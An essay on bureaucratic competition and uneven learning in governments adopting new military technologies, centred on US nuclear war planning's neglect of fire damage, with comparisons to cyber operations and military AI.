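# Bureaucratic competition and uneven learning in governments when a new technology arrives: nuclear weapons, cyber operations and military AI

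## What it means for a government to learn about a new technology

Bureaucratic competition over a new technology is the contest among parts of a government to decide what the technology is for, who will operate it and whose budget will pay for it. It usually comes with uneven learning, in which the armed forces, the spy agencies, the civilian departments and the legislature draw different conclusions at different speeds. The best-documented case is nuclear weapons after 1945. The same thing has since happened again with cyber operations (the use of computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage an opponent) and then with military artificial intelligence.

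Joseph Nye, a political scientist and former assistant secretary of defense, wrote in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (2011) that "different parts of complex institutions like governments learn different lessons at different paces", and that new technologies set off competition among bureaucracies. The United States and the Soviet Union had taken decades to adapt to nuclear weapons, and Nye asked whether their experience could help officials who were then struggling with cyber security. He thought the study of cyber strategy was chronologically at the equivalent of 1960 in the study of nuclear strategy, but conceptually closer to 1950.

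The sentence opens the third of four general lessons that Nye took from the nuclear record. The first is that technical change upsets early strategy. Strategists in 1946 assumed atomic bombs would stay scarce, and the hydrogen bomb overturned that assumption within a decade. The second is that strategists for a new weapon have little evidence to go on, and the fourth is that civilian uses of a technology complicate security policy. The third concerns relations between civilian leaders and the military. Political leaders set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to keep control of the bomb, but operational control of the deployed weapons passed to the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's bomber force, which had its own traditions and procedures.

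Nye only briefly explained why soldiers and civilians diverge. Even under civilian control, the military can keep its own operational culture, and its job requires it to assume the worst, so it does not necessarily learn the same lessons as civilians or learn them at the same rate. Nye said little about why other agencies diverge or how a government settles the competition. He also warned that historical analogies are dangerous when people take them too literally.

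### Changing the means and changing the aims

Organisational learning is a lasting change in an organisation's routines, beliefs or doctrine (an armed force's official guidance on how to fight) in response to evidence or experience. The change need not be an improvement. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe organisations as turning inferences from history into routines, which include rules, procedures, technologies and the beliefs that support them. Routines outlast the people who wrote them, so new recruits inherit the lesson without the history behind it and have little means of telling whether it was ever sound. Levitt and March also describe a "competency trap", in which an organisation gets good results from an inferior procedure, keeps using it, and so never gains enough experience with a better one to make switching worthwhile.

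The psychologist Philip Tetlock counted five ways that scholars of foreign policy use the word "learning". Some of them are incompatible, so two historians can look at the same events and disagree about whether anyone learned.

The most important distinction here is between simple learning, in which people change their means but keep their deeper goals, and complex learning, in which they revise the goals as well. Nye (1987) drew it in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, borrowing from the organisation theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who called the two single-loop and double-loop learning. A footnote in the article gives an example of simple learning. After watching the Soviet Union keep its rail-mobile SS-24 missiles in garrison, the US Air Force decided that doing the same with its own rail-mobile missiles might be safe enough, but the missiles' purpose did not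 change.

Policy on the spread of nuclear technology comes closer to the complex kind of learning, because the goals changed. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration promoted nuclear energy around the world through its Atoms for Peace programme. Washington and Moscow each gradually concluded that they could not share the technology and expect it to stay peaceful, and in 1968 they agreed the Non-Proliferation Treaty to limit its spread.

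Haas (1991), in *When Knowledge Is Power*, made nearly the same distinction in different terms. He called a change of means "adaptation" and kept "learning" for cases in which people question the theory behind a programme. His example is the World Bank, whose task in 1945 was rebuilding Europe. By 1955 the task had become industrial growth in poor countries, and by 1975 it was ending poverty. If the bank had only added new tasks to old ones, that would have been adaptation. Haas thought it had learned, because new expert knowledge about development tied the tasks together.

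Simple and complex learning can conflict. Khan and Jacobs (2014), in *The Challenges of Nuclear Learning in South Asia*, give the example of Pakistan's short-range nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Building them might count as correct simple learning if the problem is the immediate tactical one, but it can count as incorrect complex learning if the problem is stability between India and Pakistan, since the weapons may prolong the spiral in which each side's precautions frighten the other. Any assessment of how well an agency has learned therefore has to specify which problem the agency was supposed to solve.

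Simple learning is probably much more common. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Three Cultures of Management* reports that when companies learn successfully, they mostly get better at what they already do, while genuine innovations tend to be isolated and then abandoned. Ministries differ from companies, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to do better.

### Why "the government learned" is often false

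Hudson (2005), in *Foreign Policy Analysis*, points out that states are abstractions and that only human beings can act. On that view, "the government learned" is always shorthand for people in the government having learned. The shorthand is often harmless, but it misleads when only a few officials or one agency changed their minds and the rest of the government carried on as before.

In *Adaptation and Learning in Conflict Management, Reduction, and Resolution*, Bar-Siman-Tov extends a scheme by the political scientist Jack Levy to describe how an official's new belief becomes policy. Experience changes what decision-makers believe, and they conclude that their objectives require a different policy. They must then overcome obstacles and build a consensus, and finally win enough institutional and political support to put the idea into practice. The process can stop at any step. Khan and Jacobs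 mention that one ordinary way to complete it is to write the lesson into standard operating procedures.

A lesson known only to one official is lost when that official leaves, and military officers change posts often. In the computer simulations in *Organizational Learning and Personnel Turnover*, teams generally learned faster and better than hierarchies, but high turnover affected hierarchies less. These results come from a model, and real armed forces contain both teams and hierarchies.

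The opposite mistake is to assume that a new policy shows that somebody learned something. An election may have replaced the people in charge, or one faction may have prevailed without persuading anyone. Bar-Siman-Tov sensibly requires anyone who claims that a change of belief caused a change of policy to demonstrate it.

Plutonium policy in the 1970s shows that one part of a government can accept a lesson while another resists it. In 1977 the Carter administration followed the advice of a nongovernmental study, the Ford-Mitre report, and tried to slow the commercial use of plutonium, which can fuel both reactors and bombs. Nye's 2011 article recounts strong opposition from the nuclear industry, its allies in Congress and governments overseas. The White House, but not the US government as a whole, had learned the danger of plutonium by then. The nuclear specialist Peter Lavoy, whose remarks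 Khan and Jacobs record, holds that governments can learn but rarely do, and that complex learning requires leaders who challenge basic assumptions inside an organisation that rewards people for doing so.

### Three ways to explain a government decision

If a government is not one mind, its decisions cannot be explained as if one person made them. The standard starting point is *Essence of Decision* (1971), in which the political scientist Graham Allison explained the Cuban missile crisis in three different ways. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles.

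Allison's first model treats each government as a single rational actor that weighs its options and picks the best. In this model, Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba because the Soviet Union had far fewer intercontinental missiles than it had claimed, and placing shorter-range ones there was a quick way to make up the difference. Allison objected that a clever analyst can invent such an account for any decision.

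The second model explains decisions through organisational routines. Soviet crews building the launch sites camouflaged them only after American U-2 spy planes had found them. This makes little sense as strategy, but more sense given that the Soviet Union had never built nuclear missile bases abroad and gave the work to existing departments, which followed their usual procedures.

In the third model, known as bureaucratic politics, a decision results from bargaining among officials and agencies with different interests and unequal influence. Most of Kennedy's advisers at first wanted air strikes. His brother Robert, the attorney general, and his counsel Theodore Sorensen preferred a blockade. Kennedy did not want to look weak to the advocates of bombing, so he rejected a purely diplomatic response, and the group settled on the blockade. Later scholars have disputed how much this model explains.

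Learning looks different under each model. If a government is a single actor, it changes policy when new evidence arrives, and its learning cannot be uneven. If it is a collection of organisations following routines, each organisation revises its own routines, starting from what it was already doing. If policy comes from bargaining, officials use lessons as arguments and tend to find the ones that suit them. Levitt and March observe that when a policy fails, its advocates are likely to conclude that nobody pursued it vigorously enough, while its opponents conclude that it was wrong. Nye's sentence combines the second and third models, because the different lessons and paces come mostly from routines and the competition comes from bargaining.

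### The main US organisations

The armed services (the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force) recruit, train and equip forces and buy most of the weapons. The formal division of tasks among them, known as roles and missions, largely decides their budgets, so a service can use a new weapon to claim more money. In 1948 James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, asked the service chiefs, "Who will do what with what?" According to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, the agreement they reached did not end the dispute, and planners may face the same question over AI.

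Combatant commands direct forces from several services in operations. Some cover a region, such as Indo-Pacific Command. Others cover a function. Strategic Command directs the nuclear forces, and Cyber Command directs military network operations. Orders go from the president through the secretary of defense to the commander, bypassing the service chiefs. A commander planning for a war tends to want tools that work now, while a service may be considering a purchase that will last thirty years.

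Two intelligence agencies matter most here. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications, is part of the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. The Central Intelligence Agency, which runs spies and covert operations, is independent of the Pentagon. An intelligence officer who has broken into a foreign network usually wants to stay there quietly and listen, while a military commander may want to use the same access to shut the network down. When Cyber Command started work in 2010, one officer headed both it and the NSA, an arrangement called the dual-hat.

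Civilian departments handle parts of the same problems. The Department of Energy is responsible for designing and building nuclear warheads, a job that once belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission. Homeland Security helps protect civilian networks, the State Department negotiates with other governments, and the Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips. Civilians also run the Pentagon, and the National Security Council staff in the White House tries to coordinate everyone.

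Congress funds agencies and writes the laws that assign their tasks. Each congressional committee oversees its own agencies, so a dispute between two agencies can easily become a dispute between two committees. Nye warned that cyber security could produce an "iron triangle" of executive agencies, congressional committees and industry that protect one another's interests.

Private suppliers range from missile and warship builders, whose main customer may be the Pentagon, to software and AI companies, which have many other customers. The software and AI companies often know more about the technology than the officials who buy it, and they can afford to turn down a government contract.

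### Nuclear, cyber and AI compared

These organisations have faced three quite different technologies. Nye set out most of the contrasts between nuclear weapons and cyber operations in 2011. Military AI resembles cyber operations on some points and neither technology on others.

| | Nuclear weapons | Cyber operations | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who invented it | Governments, in secret wartime programmes | The Pentagon funded the first network; universities and companies built most of what followed | University and company researchers, partly with public money |
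| Who owns it | States | Mostly private firms; in 2011 about 90% of US military communications used civilian networks | Companies own the leading models, and anyone can download some others |
| Cost of entry | Very high | Low for a simple attack, high for sabotage of a well-guarded site | Very high to train a leading model, low to adapt an existing one |
| Evidence of use | Two bombs in 1945, then tests, accidents and false alarms | Plentiful for spying and crime, thin for war between states | Plentiful in civilian life; partial and often secret in war |
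| Visibility of use | Unmistakable | Intrusions can go unnoticed for long periods and are hard to trace | Often hidden inside other systems |

Who owns a technology affects what agencies compete over. The government already had the atomic bomb and no service could buy one, so the early nuclear contest was about which body the president and Congress would entrust with it. An agency that wants an AI model can often sign a contract for one, and may be using it before any rival or overseer has formed a view.

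When evidence is scarce, it affects who gets listened to. In the early 1960s Alain Enthoven, a young civilian analyst at the Pentagon, was arguing with an officer about war plans when he said, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." Combat experience would normally have settled the argument in the officer's favour, but neither man had fought a nuclear war. There is far more experience with cyber operations, but it is scattered. Companies have a financial reason to conceal break-ins, and intelligence agencies keep their successes secret, so each organisation learns from the incidents it happens to see. With military AI, even people who witness a failure may be unsure what caused it. When a strike hits the wrong building, the fault may lie with the software, the data or the officer who approved it.

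## Why agencies draw different lessons from the same technology

When there is little evidence about a technology, what an agency learns depends mainly on what its staff set out to measure. Scholars have two explanations for why agencies measure different things. One is that an agency's past work shapes what its people notice and know how to count. The other is that officials in every agency see mostly the same facts and argue for whatever brings their own agency money and authority. The history of nuclear war planning is the best-documented case for the first explanation, and the records of Cold War crises can be used to test the second.

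### Organisational frames

Lynn Eden, a Stanford scholar, developed the first explanation most fully in *Whole World on Fire* (2004). She asked why American planners spent half a century learning to predict what nuclear blast would destroy but left nuclear fire out of their calculations. She attributes this to the organisational frame, an organisation's settled way of deciding what counts as a problem or a solution. Her fuller definition, which the historian of technology Thomas Hughes quotes in *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire* (2006), also includes how people represent a problem, which strategies they use on it and what requirements a solution has to meet.

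An organisation's frame begins with its mission, which makes some questions urgent. An air force that intends to destroy factories needs to know how close a bomb must land to bring one down, so it hires structural engineers, who measure what they were trained to measure. They put the results into tables, manuals and computer programs, which later staff use without reopening the question. Evidence of another kind may still turn up, but the tables have no column for it and nobody has the job of collecting it. In *Response to My Critics*, Eden (2006) explains that she adapted the idea of frames from the sociologist Wiebe Bijker, who had studied communities of inventors, but started from an organisation's history and goals because these determine whom it recruits.

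In Levitt and March's competency trap, people cling to an inferior procedure. A frame can do harm even when the procedure people use within it is excellent, because of what the frame leaves out.

A frame also determines which questions make sense to people. Eden describes a briefing on the American nuclear war plan in which an officer gave the results as the percentage of each type of target destroyed. Someone in the audience asked, "How many people do you kill?" The officer replied that the subject was "counter-military operations" and continued the briefing.

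### Blast and fire

A nuclear explosion destroys buildings mainly through blast and fire. Its shock wave raises the air pressure far above normal, and strong winds follow. Engineers call this rise in pressure overpressure and measure it in pounds per square inch (psi). The fireball gives off enough heat to ignite paper, wood and furnishings over a wide area. If enough fires start together, they can merge into a mass fire, or firestorm, which draws in violent winds from all sides.

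Eden's main example is a 300-kiloton weapon, 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon. The historian William Burr summarises it in *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (2004), a collection of declassified documents. Less than a mile away, the overpressure would reach 36 psi, about the same as directly beneath the Hiroshima bomb. Within tens of minutes, a mass fire would cover 40 to 65 square miles, a circle with a radius of roughly 3.5 to 4.5 miles.

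Estimates of how much fire adds to the damage vary considerably, partly because the reach of blast depends on the height of the explosion and the strength of the buildings. Eden calls a doubling "very conservative". According to Burr, a 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon office that researched weapons effects, put the radius of fire damage at two to five times that of blast damage. Area grows with the square of the radius, so even the low end of that range means four times the area. In Physics & Society (2005), Eden limited her claim to modern weapons and "many targets of interest", for which she said fire reaches substantially farther than blast under almost all conditions.

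Eden traces the neglect of fire to precision bombing, the doctrine that American airmen developed before the Second World War. They planned to win by destroying particular factories, railway yards and power plants, so they judged a bomb by the structures it knocked down and treated fire that spread through the surrounding city as a by-product. American bombers went on to burn Tokyo and many other Japanese cities, but analysts kept judging bombs by the structures they knocked down. After Japan surrendered, the US Strategic Bombing Survey sent teams to Hiroshima and Nagasaki with instructions to quantify the blast damage. Harold Brode, a physicist who spent decades studying weapons effects, recalled in a letter to Physics Today (2005) that some of the people who wrote the survey were annoyed that fire damage was hindering their work on blast.

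By the early 1950s, analysts in Air Force intelligence had built the Vulnerability Number system, which rated each target's resistance to blast and predicted blast damage with considerable accuracy. Nuclear tests improved the system but excluded fire from the evidence. John Lewis, who planned nuclear tests for the Defense Department until 1974, explained how in a letter to Physics Today titled *Book Review on Fire*. Engineers first used evidence from damaged buildings in Japan. Once testing was under way in Nevada and the Pacific, they relied on purpose-built structures and ran ignition experiments separately so that one effect would not disturb the measurement of another. Before a test in March 1953, staff made a house highly fire-resistant, so the well-known photographs of its destruction show only blast damage. Brode adds that civil engineers played an important part in developing the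 targeting method, but no comparable fire experts were involved.

Other people in government did see the problem. In 1952 three analysts at RAND, the Air Force's civilian research organisation, concluded that a five-megaton bomb on a city would cause a firestorm as far as four miles out, and RAND's briefings on the study reached President Truman. In 1960 a new Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff, under the head of the Strategic Air Command, wrote the first unified plan for nuclear war and counted only blast. Within two weeks three senior officials objected:

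- Thomas Gates, the secretary of defense, worried that leaving out heat and radiation might be inflating the number of weapons the plan required.
- George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, complained that the planners had neglected fire and fallout.
- Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, told his admirals it was "certain that there will be many firestorms" beyond the area of blast damage.

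The planning staff answered in June 1961 that firestorms "may or may not occur", citing Nagasaki, where they believed there had been none. The physicist Theodore Postol has since argued that there was one, and that the city's sloping valley acted as its chimney. Whoever is right about Nagasaki, the planners were inconsistent, because they responded to uncertainty about blast with years of tests but took uncertainty about fire as a reason to stop investigating it.

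Fire prediction came close to adoption in the following decades. Brode began working on the problem in the late 1970s, and in a 1983 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, he and Richard Small argued that planners could predict fire damage as reliably as blast damage. The dispute was largely about scale. Researchers who thought fire unpredictable modeled it as spreading from place to place, so that the result depended on many chance local events. Brode and Small started from the fact that a nuclear explosion ignites a very large number of fires at once across a whole area, which makes the spread of any single fire matter much less. Their method could have produced a combined rating for fire and blast.

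Brode won considerable support, but the targeting staff kept asking for more work and questioning whether the difference in damage justified the cost. In 1992 the staff decided against the change, and its deputy director, Vice Admiral Michael Colley, cancelled further research. "Fire is gravy," Colley said in an interview that Eden quotes, meaning that it made an already devastating attack worse and did not need to be measured. That is a fair argument when judging whether a target will be destroyed, but a poor one when deciding how many weapons the country needs or estimating how many people will die.

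Some research on nuclear fire continued. The Nautilus Institute lists an 83-page guide to the subject that Brode wrote for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency in 2000. Eden reported in *Physics & Society* that, as of October 2004, the war plan still did not count fire as a means of destroying targets, although a small effort to predict unintended fire damage was under way.

### Was fire predictable?

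Other serious analysts shared the planners' view. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, concluded after what it called intense study that there was no basis for estimating the probability of a mass fire.

The physicist Peter Zimmerman made a broader objection in a 2005 review of Eden's *Whole World on Fire*. He wrote that specialists had long known, as a rule of thumb, that radiation is the main killer for weapons of a kiloton or two, blast for those of up to perhaps 100 kilotons, and fire for anything larger. Hans Bethe had published maps of the effects in *Scientific American* in 1950. Reliable methods for calculating mass fires did not exist until the 1980s. Zimmerman thought Eden was alleging a conspiracy, whereas he blamed the absence of mass fires from war plans on secrecy, pressure and ordinary inertia.

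Zimmerman also argued that Eden's Pentagon example exaggerated fire by placing the explosion too low. For two weapons to have comparable blast effects, the ratio of their heights must equal the cube root of the ratio of their yields:

h₁ / h₂ = (W₁ / W₂)^(1/3)

The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of 15 kilotons and exploded at about 1,800 feet. A 300-kiloton weapon has 20 times the yield, and the cube root of 20 is about 2.7, so the equivalent burst height is nearly 5,000 feet. At 1,500 feet, the blast would cover less ground and the fire would look larger relative to the blast. Brode replied that a low burst was a reasonable choice against the Pentagon, which has vital offices several levels underground.

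Eden replied in Physics Today that Zimmerman had got her example wrong, and he apologised for misstating the yields and heights. She also denied alleging a conspiracy and said her book argues "vigorously" against explaining the omission by organisational interests. Lewis and Brode, who had both worked inside the programme, agreed that there had been no conspiracy, and Lewis described the process as a kind of "group-think".

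The height of the burst matters much more to the size of Eden's estimate than to her main argument. By Zimmerman's rule of thumb, fire is the chief effect of large weapons, and the American and Russian warheads Eden had in mind had yields of 300 kilotons or more. Zimmerman is right that the calculations were missing, but that fits her account as well as his, since nobody had paid for comparable research on fire. It also cannot explain the agencies' failure to change after 1983, when a method existed. Zimmerman himself conceded that the targeting agencies had failed to change for five decades "even when new and good information was provided".

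Eden admits that she could still turn out to be wrong about the physics. She had meant to stay neutral between the two camps, but she says Postol and Brode persuaded her because they reasoned from simple physics and their results agreed with historical data. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson doubted whether the computer code Brode had borrowed from another field was reliable for this purpose, and Eden offered only a preliminary answer. There may also have been good reasons to care less about fire, because it does little damage to a missile in a buried concrete silo, the sort of target the Air Force most wanted to hit.

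Hughes suggested another motive, that officials avoided the subject because the effects were too horrible or because the public would have been revolted. Eden had looked for such a motive and found no special sensitivity about fire among the planners, and no fear that their calculations would reach the public. She acknowledges that a study of senior Air Force officers might find more.

### Where you stand depends on where you sit

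The blast frame may still have suited the Air Force, because a plan that underestimates the damage each weapon does calls for more weapons. Some of the record supports this. In 1957 Captain John Morse, an aide at the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that a Pentagon study had shown that smaller weapons could do the job if planners counted all their effects. He wrote that the Pentagon had suppressed the study and destroyed every copy. Burke had motives too, since he regarded the new planning staff as an Air Force power play.

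An agency's interests do not fully explain the lessons it draws, however. In March 1957 Gerard Smith, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, briefed Secretary of State John Foster Dulles on what a nuclear attack would do to the Soviet Union, and he too measured the devastation by overpressure. The State Department had no bombers to buy, but it had adopted the standard measure along with the information.

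People usually sum up the interest explanation with the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit", which Graham Allison made famous as part of his bureaucratic politics model. It means that an official's job predicts the policy they will recommend. *Informing the Leader* (Schub 2022, with its supporting information) tests this claim using 61 occasions between 1953 and 1979 when presidents and their advisers considered using force. The evidence is 5,404 statements by 176 speakers, drawn from 382 documents that are either memos to the president or records of meetings the president attended.

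Schub measured three things:

- **Subject matter.** He sorted 475 passages by hand into military ones (an opponent's forces and weapons) and political ones (its domestic politics, its resolve, and whether battlefield success would achieve the political aim). A research assistant agreed on 82% of them. A program then learned from these passages to sort the rest, with 88% accuracy in tests.
- **Uncertainty.** He calculated what share of each agency's words came from a list of 96, such as "possibility" and "approximately".
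- **Hawkishness.** He read the records of each crisis and judged whether civilian officials from State or from Defense had favoured the more aggressive policy.

State Department officials were about 60% more likely than officials from other agencies to concentrate on an opponent's politics, and the gap was clearest against the Pentagon. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, Defense officials compared air strikes with mining harbours, while State officials talked about how the Soviet Union and North Korea would react. When the comparison is made within each crisis, the gap with the Pentagon remains statistically significant but the gap with all other agencies combined does not, so the 60% figure is less reliable than it looks.

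State officials also expressed more uncertainty. Hedging words made up 5.6% of their speech and 5.0% of other officials' speech, a relative difference of 12%, plus or minus 11 points. When officials discussed their own fields, politics for State and military matters for the Pentagon, the difference rose to 38%, plus or minus 27 points. During the 1965 crisis in the Dominican Republic, Defense officials were sure that two American divisions or fewer could stabilise the island, while State officials warned that they did not know which side some Dominican troops were on. Counting hedging words is a crude measure and the margins are wide, but the result fits the idea that people learn the limits of the evidence in the field they work in.

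In Schub's study of crises, an adviser's department did not predict how aggressive a policy the adviser favored. Pentagon civilians took the more aggressive position in 18 crises and State officials in 15, and in the other 28 there was no real difference. In 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird supported bombing Cambodia and Secretary of State William Rogers opposed it. Three years later Laird opposed using B-52 bombers against industrial sites in Hanoi and Haiphong, and Rogers went along with it. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, State wanted to send supplies faster than Defense did. Schub gave each crisis a single coding even when advisers changed their minds partway through, and accepts that other scholars could reasonably disagree with some of the codings, but changing a few would not produce a large gap between the departments.

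### Advisers, presidents and what is left of the saying

If advisers' jobs do not predict the advice they give, their personal views may. For *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (2024), Jost, Kertzer, Schub and colleagues collected records of 2,685 meetings between presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They estimated how hawkish each of 1,134 participants was by comparing biographies with surveys of Cold War foreign-policy elites, which avoided inferring people's views from the decisions the study was meant to explain. They then counted the decisions taken against adversaries, such as threats and uses of force.

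Moving from the least to the most hawkish set of advisers tripled the expected number of such decisions per meeting, from 0.14 to 0.42. The president's own hawkishness made almost no difference, but that result is weak because the sample included only eight presidents.

Stephen Krasner, Robert Art, and Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond all attacked Allison's model of bureaucratic politics, and their strongest argument is that the president has power over the departments. The president appoints department heads, decides who gets a hearing and can dismiss anyone who puts a department's interests ahead of the president's. Kennedy removed senior CIA officials after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and Lyndon Johnson shut his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, out of discussions on Vietnam after Humphrey opposed escalation. A president who can choose like-minded advisers has little reason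 to fear that they will come to put their departments first. The critics add that the claim that officials' positions follow their departments' interests becomes untestable if its defenders can always find some departmental interest behind a hawkish secretary of state.

Schub's third finding fits these critics' view, but the larger study supports them only in part. Hawkishness varied between 5.6 and 27 times as much within administrations as between them. If presidents simply hired people who agreed with them, advisers within one administration would resemble one another. Presidents also choose people for their experience, connections and range of views, and end up hearing advice they did not select for.

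An official's organisation still matters to some extent. In the same team's main models, each additional participant from the Defense Department was associated with decisions that were roughly 14% to 22% more conflictual, and each one from an intelligence agency with decisions 36% to 38% more conflictual, after controlling for how hawkish the participants were. Part of this association may arise because presidents invite more of these officials when force is already likely, although the models also control for the meeting's topic. *The Role of Advisors*, a later chapter by Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2025), lists organisational affiliation, personal outlook and social surroundings as influences on advice.

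The argument from presidential power is weakest in the fire case, because a president who can overrule an adviser is still unlikely to overrule a method of calculation that nobody has mentioned. Eisenhower told his naval aide that Kistiakowsky's briefing on the war plan had "frightened the devil out of me", and he wondered whether one strike on each target might be enough instead of ten. He left office two months later with the plan intact. Eden found that presidential directives left the military a great deal of freedom over the details, and she saw no sign that the first Bush administration had any hand in the 1992 decision on fire.

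Both sets of records come from meetings about foreign policy, most of them with the president present or receiving the advice directly, so they do not show how agencies behave over budgets or procurement. Schub expects that self-interest may matter more outside crises, when leaders pay less attention and decisions bring agencies clearer rewards, and among officials who rarely deal with the president. His findings therefore give good reason to doubt that diplomats will advise peace and defence officials war, but very little reason to doubt that an air force will ask for aircraft.

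## Why some agencies learn faster than others

Agencies that measure different things tend to reach different conclusions, but even those that measure the same thing can reach the same conclusion years apart. How quickly an agency learns depends partly on how many relevant events its staff hear about, whether any of them can interpret those events, how well the old method seems to be working, and whether a crisis occurs.

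### How much evidence reaches an agency

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Two offices operate the same system. The staff of each think there is a 10% chance that it fails unsafely, meaning that a fault makes it dangerous instead of shutting it down. In odds, that is 1 to 9. Suppose that each incident they hear about doubles the odds. After n incidents:

odds = 2ⁿ / 9

After six incidents the odds are about 7 to 1, or 88%. After a seventh they are about 14 to 1, or 93%, so the staff need seven to pass 90%. An office with four incidents a year reaches seven in under two years, while an office with one every two years needs 14 years. If they pool their reports, both hear of four and a half incidents a year and pass 90% in about a year and a half.

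Pooling evidence saves the quiet office more than 12 years but the busy office only about ten weeks, so the office with most of the evidence has less to gain from sharing it.

The calculation also assumes that both offices interpret incidents in the same way. If staff treat each incident as weak evidence and raise the odds that the system is dangerous by only a fifth, they need 25 incidents, which takes even the busy office more than six years. If they instead take every harmless ending as a sign that the safeguards work and halve the odds, after seven incidents they put the chance of danger below one in a thousand, so more experience makes them more confident in a dangerous system.

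Secrecy reduces the number of incidents that people hear about, and some of it begins with the operators themselves. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (2003), a debate with the theorist Kenneth Waltz, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan writes that military commanders have good reason to blame an accident on the operator. Doing so clears the commanders, and firing an operator usually costs less than changing a procedure. Operators know this, so they avoid reporting incidents when they can. During the Cuban missile crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana seriously breached safety rules by rigging their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them immediately on their own. Investigators looked into this after the crisis, but altered evidence kept higher authorities from finding out.

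Classification hides much of what people do report. According to *USAF Nuclear Accidents prior to 1967*, a post on a mailing list about system safety, the journalist Eric Schlosser requested the records of nuclear incidents for the ten years to 1967 and received 245 pages. The writer of the post could not find one of the incidents in Sagan's earlier book, *The Limits of Safety* (1993), for which Sagan had made similar inquiries.

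An opponent's secrecy can also keep an agency from learning that its security has failed. In the early 1970s an American submarine, the Halibut, tapped a Soviet cable under the Sea of Okhotsk that carried messages to a missile-submarine base. The Soviet navy had left many of the messages unencrypted because it thought the waters were safe, and the Americans obtained the submarines' patrol orders. The Soviet General Staff saw no sign of a problem and kept using the cable until a spy revealed the tap.

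### People who can use the evidence

Staff can make little use of evidence if they don't recognise that it matters. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) introduced the term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. Cohen and Levinthal argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm's people already know. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because they better understood the underlying concepts. Firms that do their own research are also better at using research done elsewhere.

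Hiring one expert is often not enough. Cohen and Levinthal describe "gatekeepers" who follow outside developments and translate them for colleagues, but the colleagues need some background of their own to use the translation. When a technology is changing quickly and nobody knows which part of the organisation will need the news, it is better for many people to have outside contacts. This can make internal communication harder, because people communicate more easily when they share a specialised language. But if the whole staff share that language too completely, they may stop taking in ideas from elsewhere, a condition known as "not invented here".

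Early neglect also makes later learning harder. A firm that does not invest in a field at the start may be unable to recognise an important later development, and so see no reason to invest then either. All this evidence is about companies. A government agency may stay behind for longer, since competitors are unlikely to put it out of business. The same problem could contribute to the uneven adoption of AI across the armed services.

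Work on nuclear warhead safety shows the value and limits of absorptive capacity. In 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the American air base at Thule in Greenland. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineered much of the equipment inside American nuclear weapons, then set up a group under Stan Spray to burn and crush components and see how they failed. The engineers learned that fire could char a circuit board until its insulation conducted electricity. By 1972 they had worked out how to design weapons that would stay safe in a fire or a crash. But the Pentagon kept older weapons without these protections on quick-reaction alert until 1990.

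Lack of understanding was not the main cause of the delay. From 1975 Spray took the burned circuit boards to briefings, and a colleague estimated that more than 5,000 people from outside the laboratory had seen them by 1990. Spray remembered most listeners as receptive. But refitting old weapons would have cost money, and some managers at Sandia objected that recommending it would imply that the laboratory's earlier work had been imperfect. Sagan's *On the Brink*, a review of Schlosser's *Command and Control* in The American Scholar, adds that senior Air Force officers and civilians often opposed the new devices because they feared a loss of readiness.

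### When the old method still works

Levitt and March argue that people fall into a competency trap, sticking with an inferior method, because they are learning which method to choose while also learning to use their chosen method better.

Suppose an old method can score at most 60 and staff already get 55 from it. A new one could eventually score 90 but gives beginners only 40. If staff choose whichever method scores better each year, they will keep the old one and never get past 60. Levitt and March add that staff are less likely to get stuck this way when the new method has much more potential than the old one. They are more likely to get stuck if they move quickly between methods, and less likely if they learn the new one quickly. A fair trial should therefore give staff time to practise the new method before anyone compares the scores.

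Everyday feedback also favours the old method. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) distinguishes exploitation (refining what an organisation already does) from exploration (trying something new). The rewards of exploitation are more certain, arrive sooner and go to people closer to the work, so an organisation that simply follows its feedback will usually drift towards exploitation.

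The Strategic Air Command followed this pattern in the mid-1950s. It planned to send its bombers in a crisis to bases around the edge of the Soviet Union. The plan rested on routines from the Second World War, when the Air Force did not have to worry about air strikes on its long-range bomber bases. Air Force rules also required each base to keep its facilities close together, which saved money on pipes and roads but made the base easier to destroy. Analysts at RAND pointed out that a surprise Soviet attack could catch the bombers on the ground. According to Sagan, the command's officers resisted because they feared outside interference and embarrassment before Congress. The analysts succeeded only when they went around these officers and briefed senior Air Force leaders, who decided to operate the bombers from bases in the United States and refuel them in flight.

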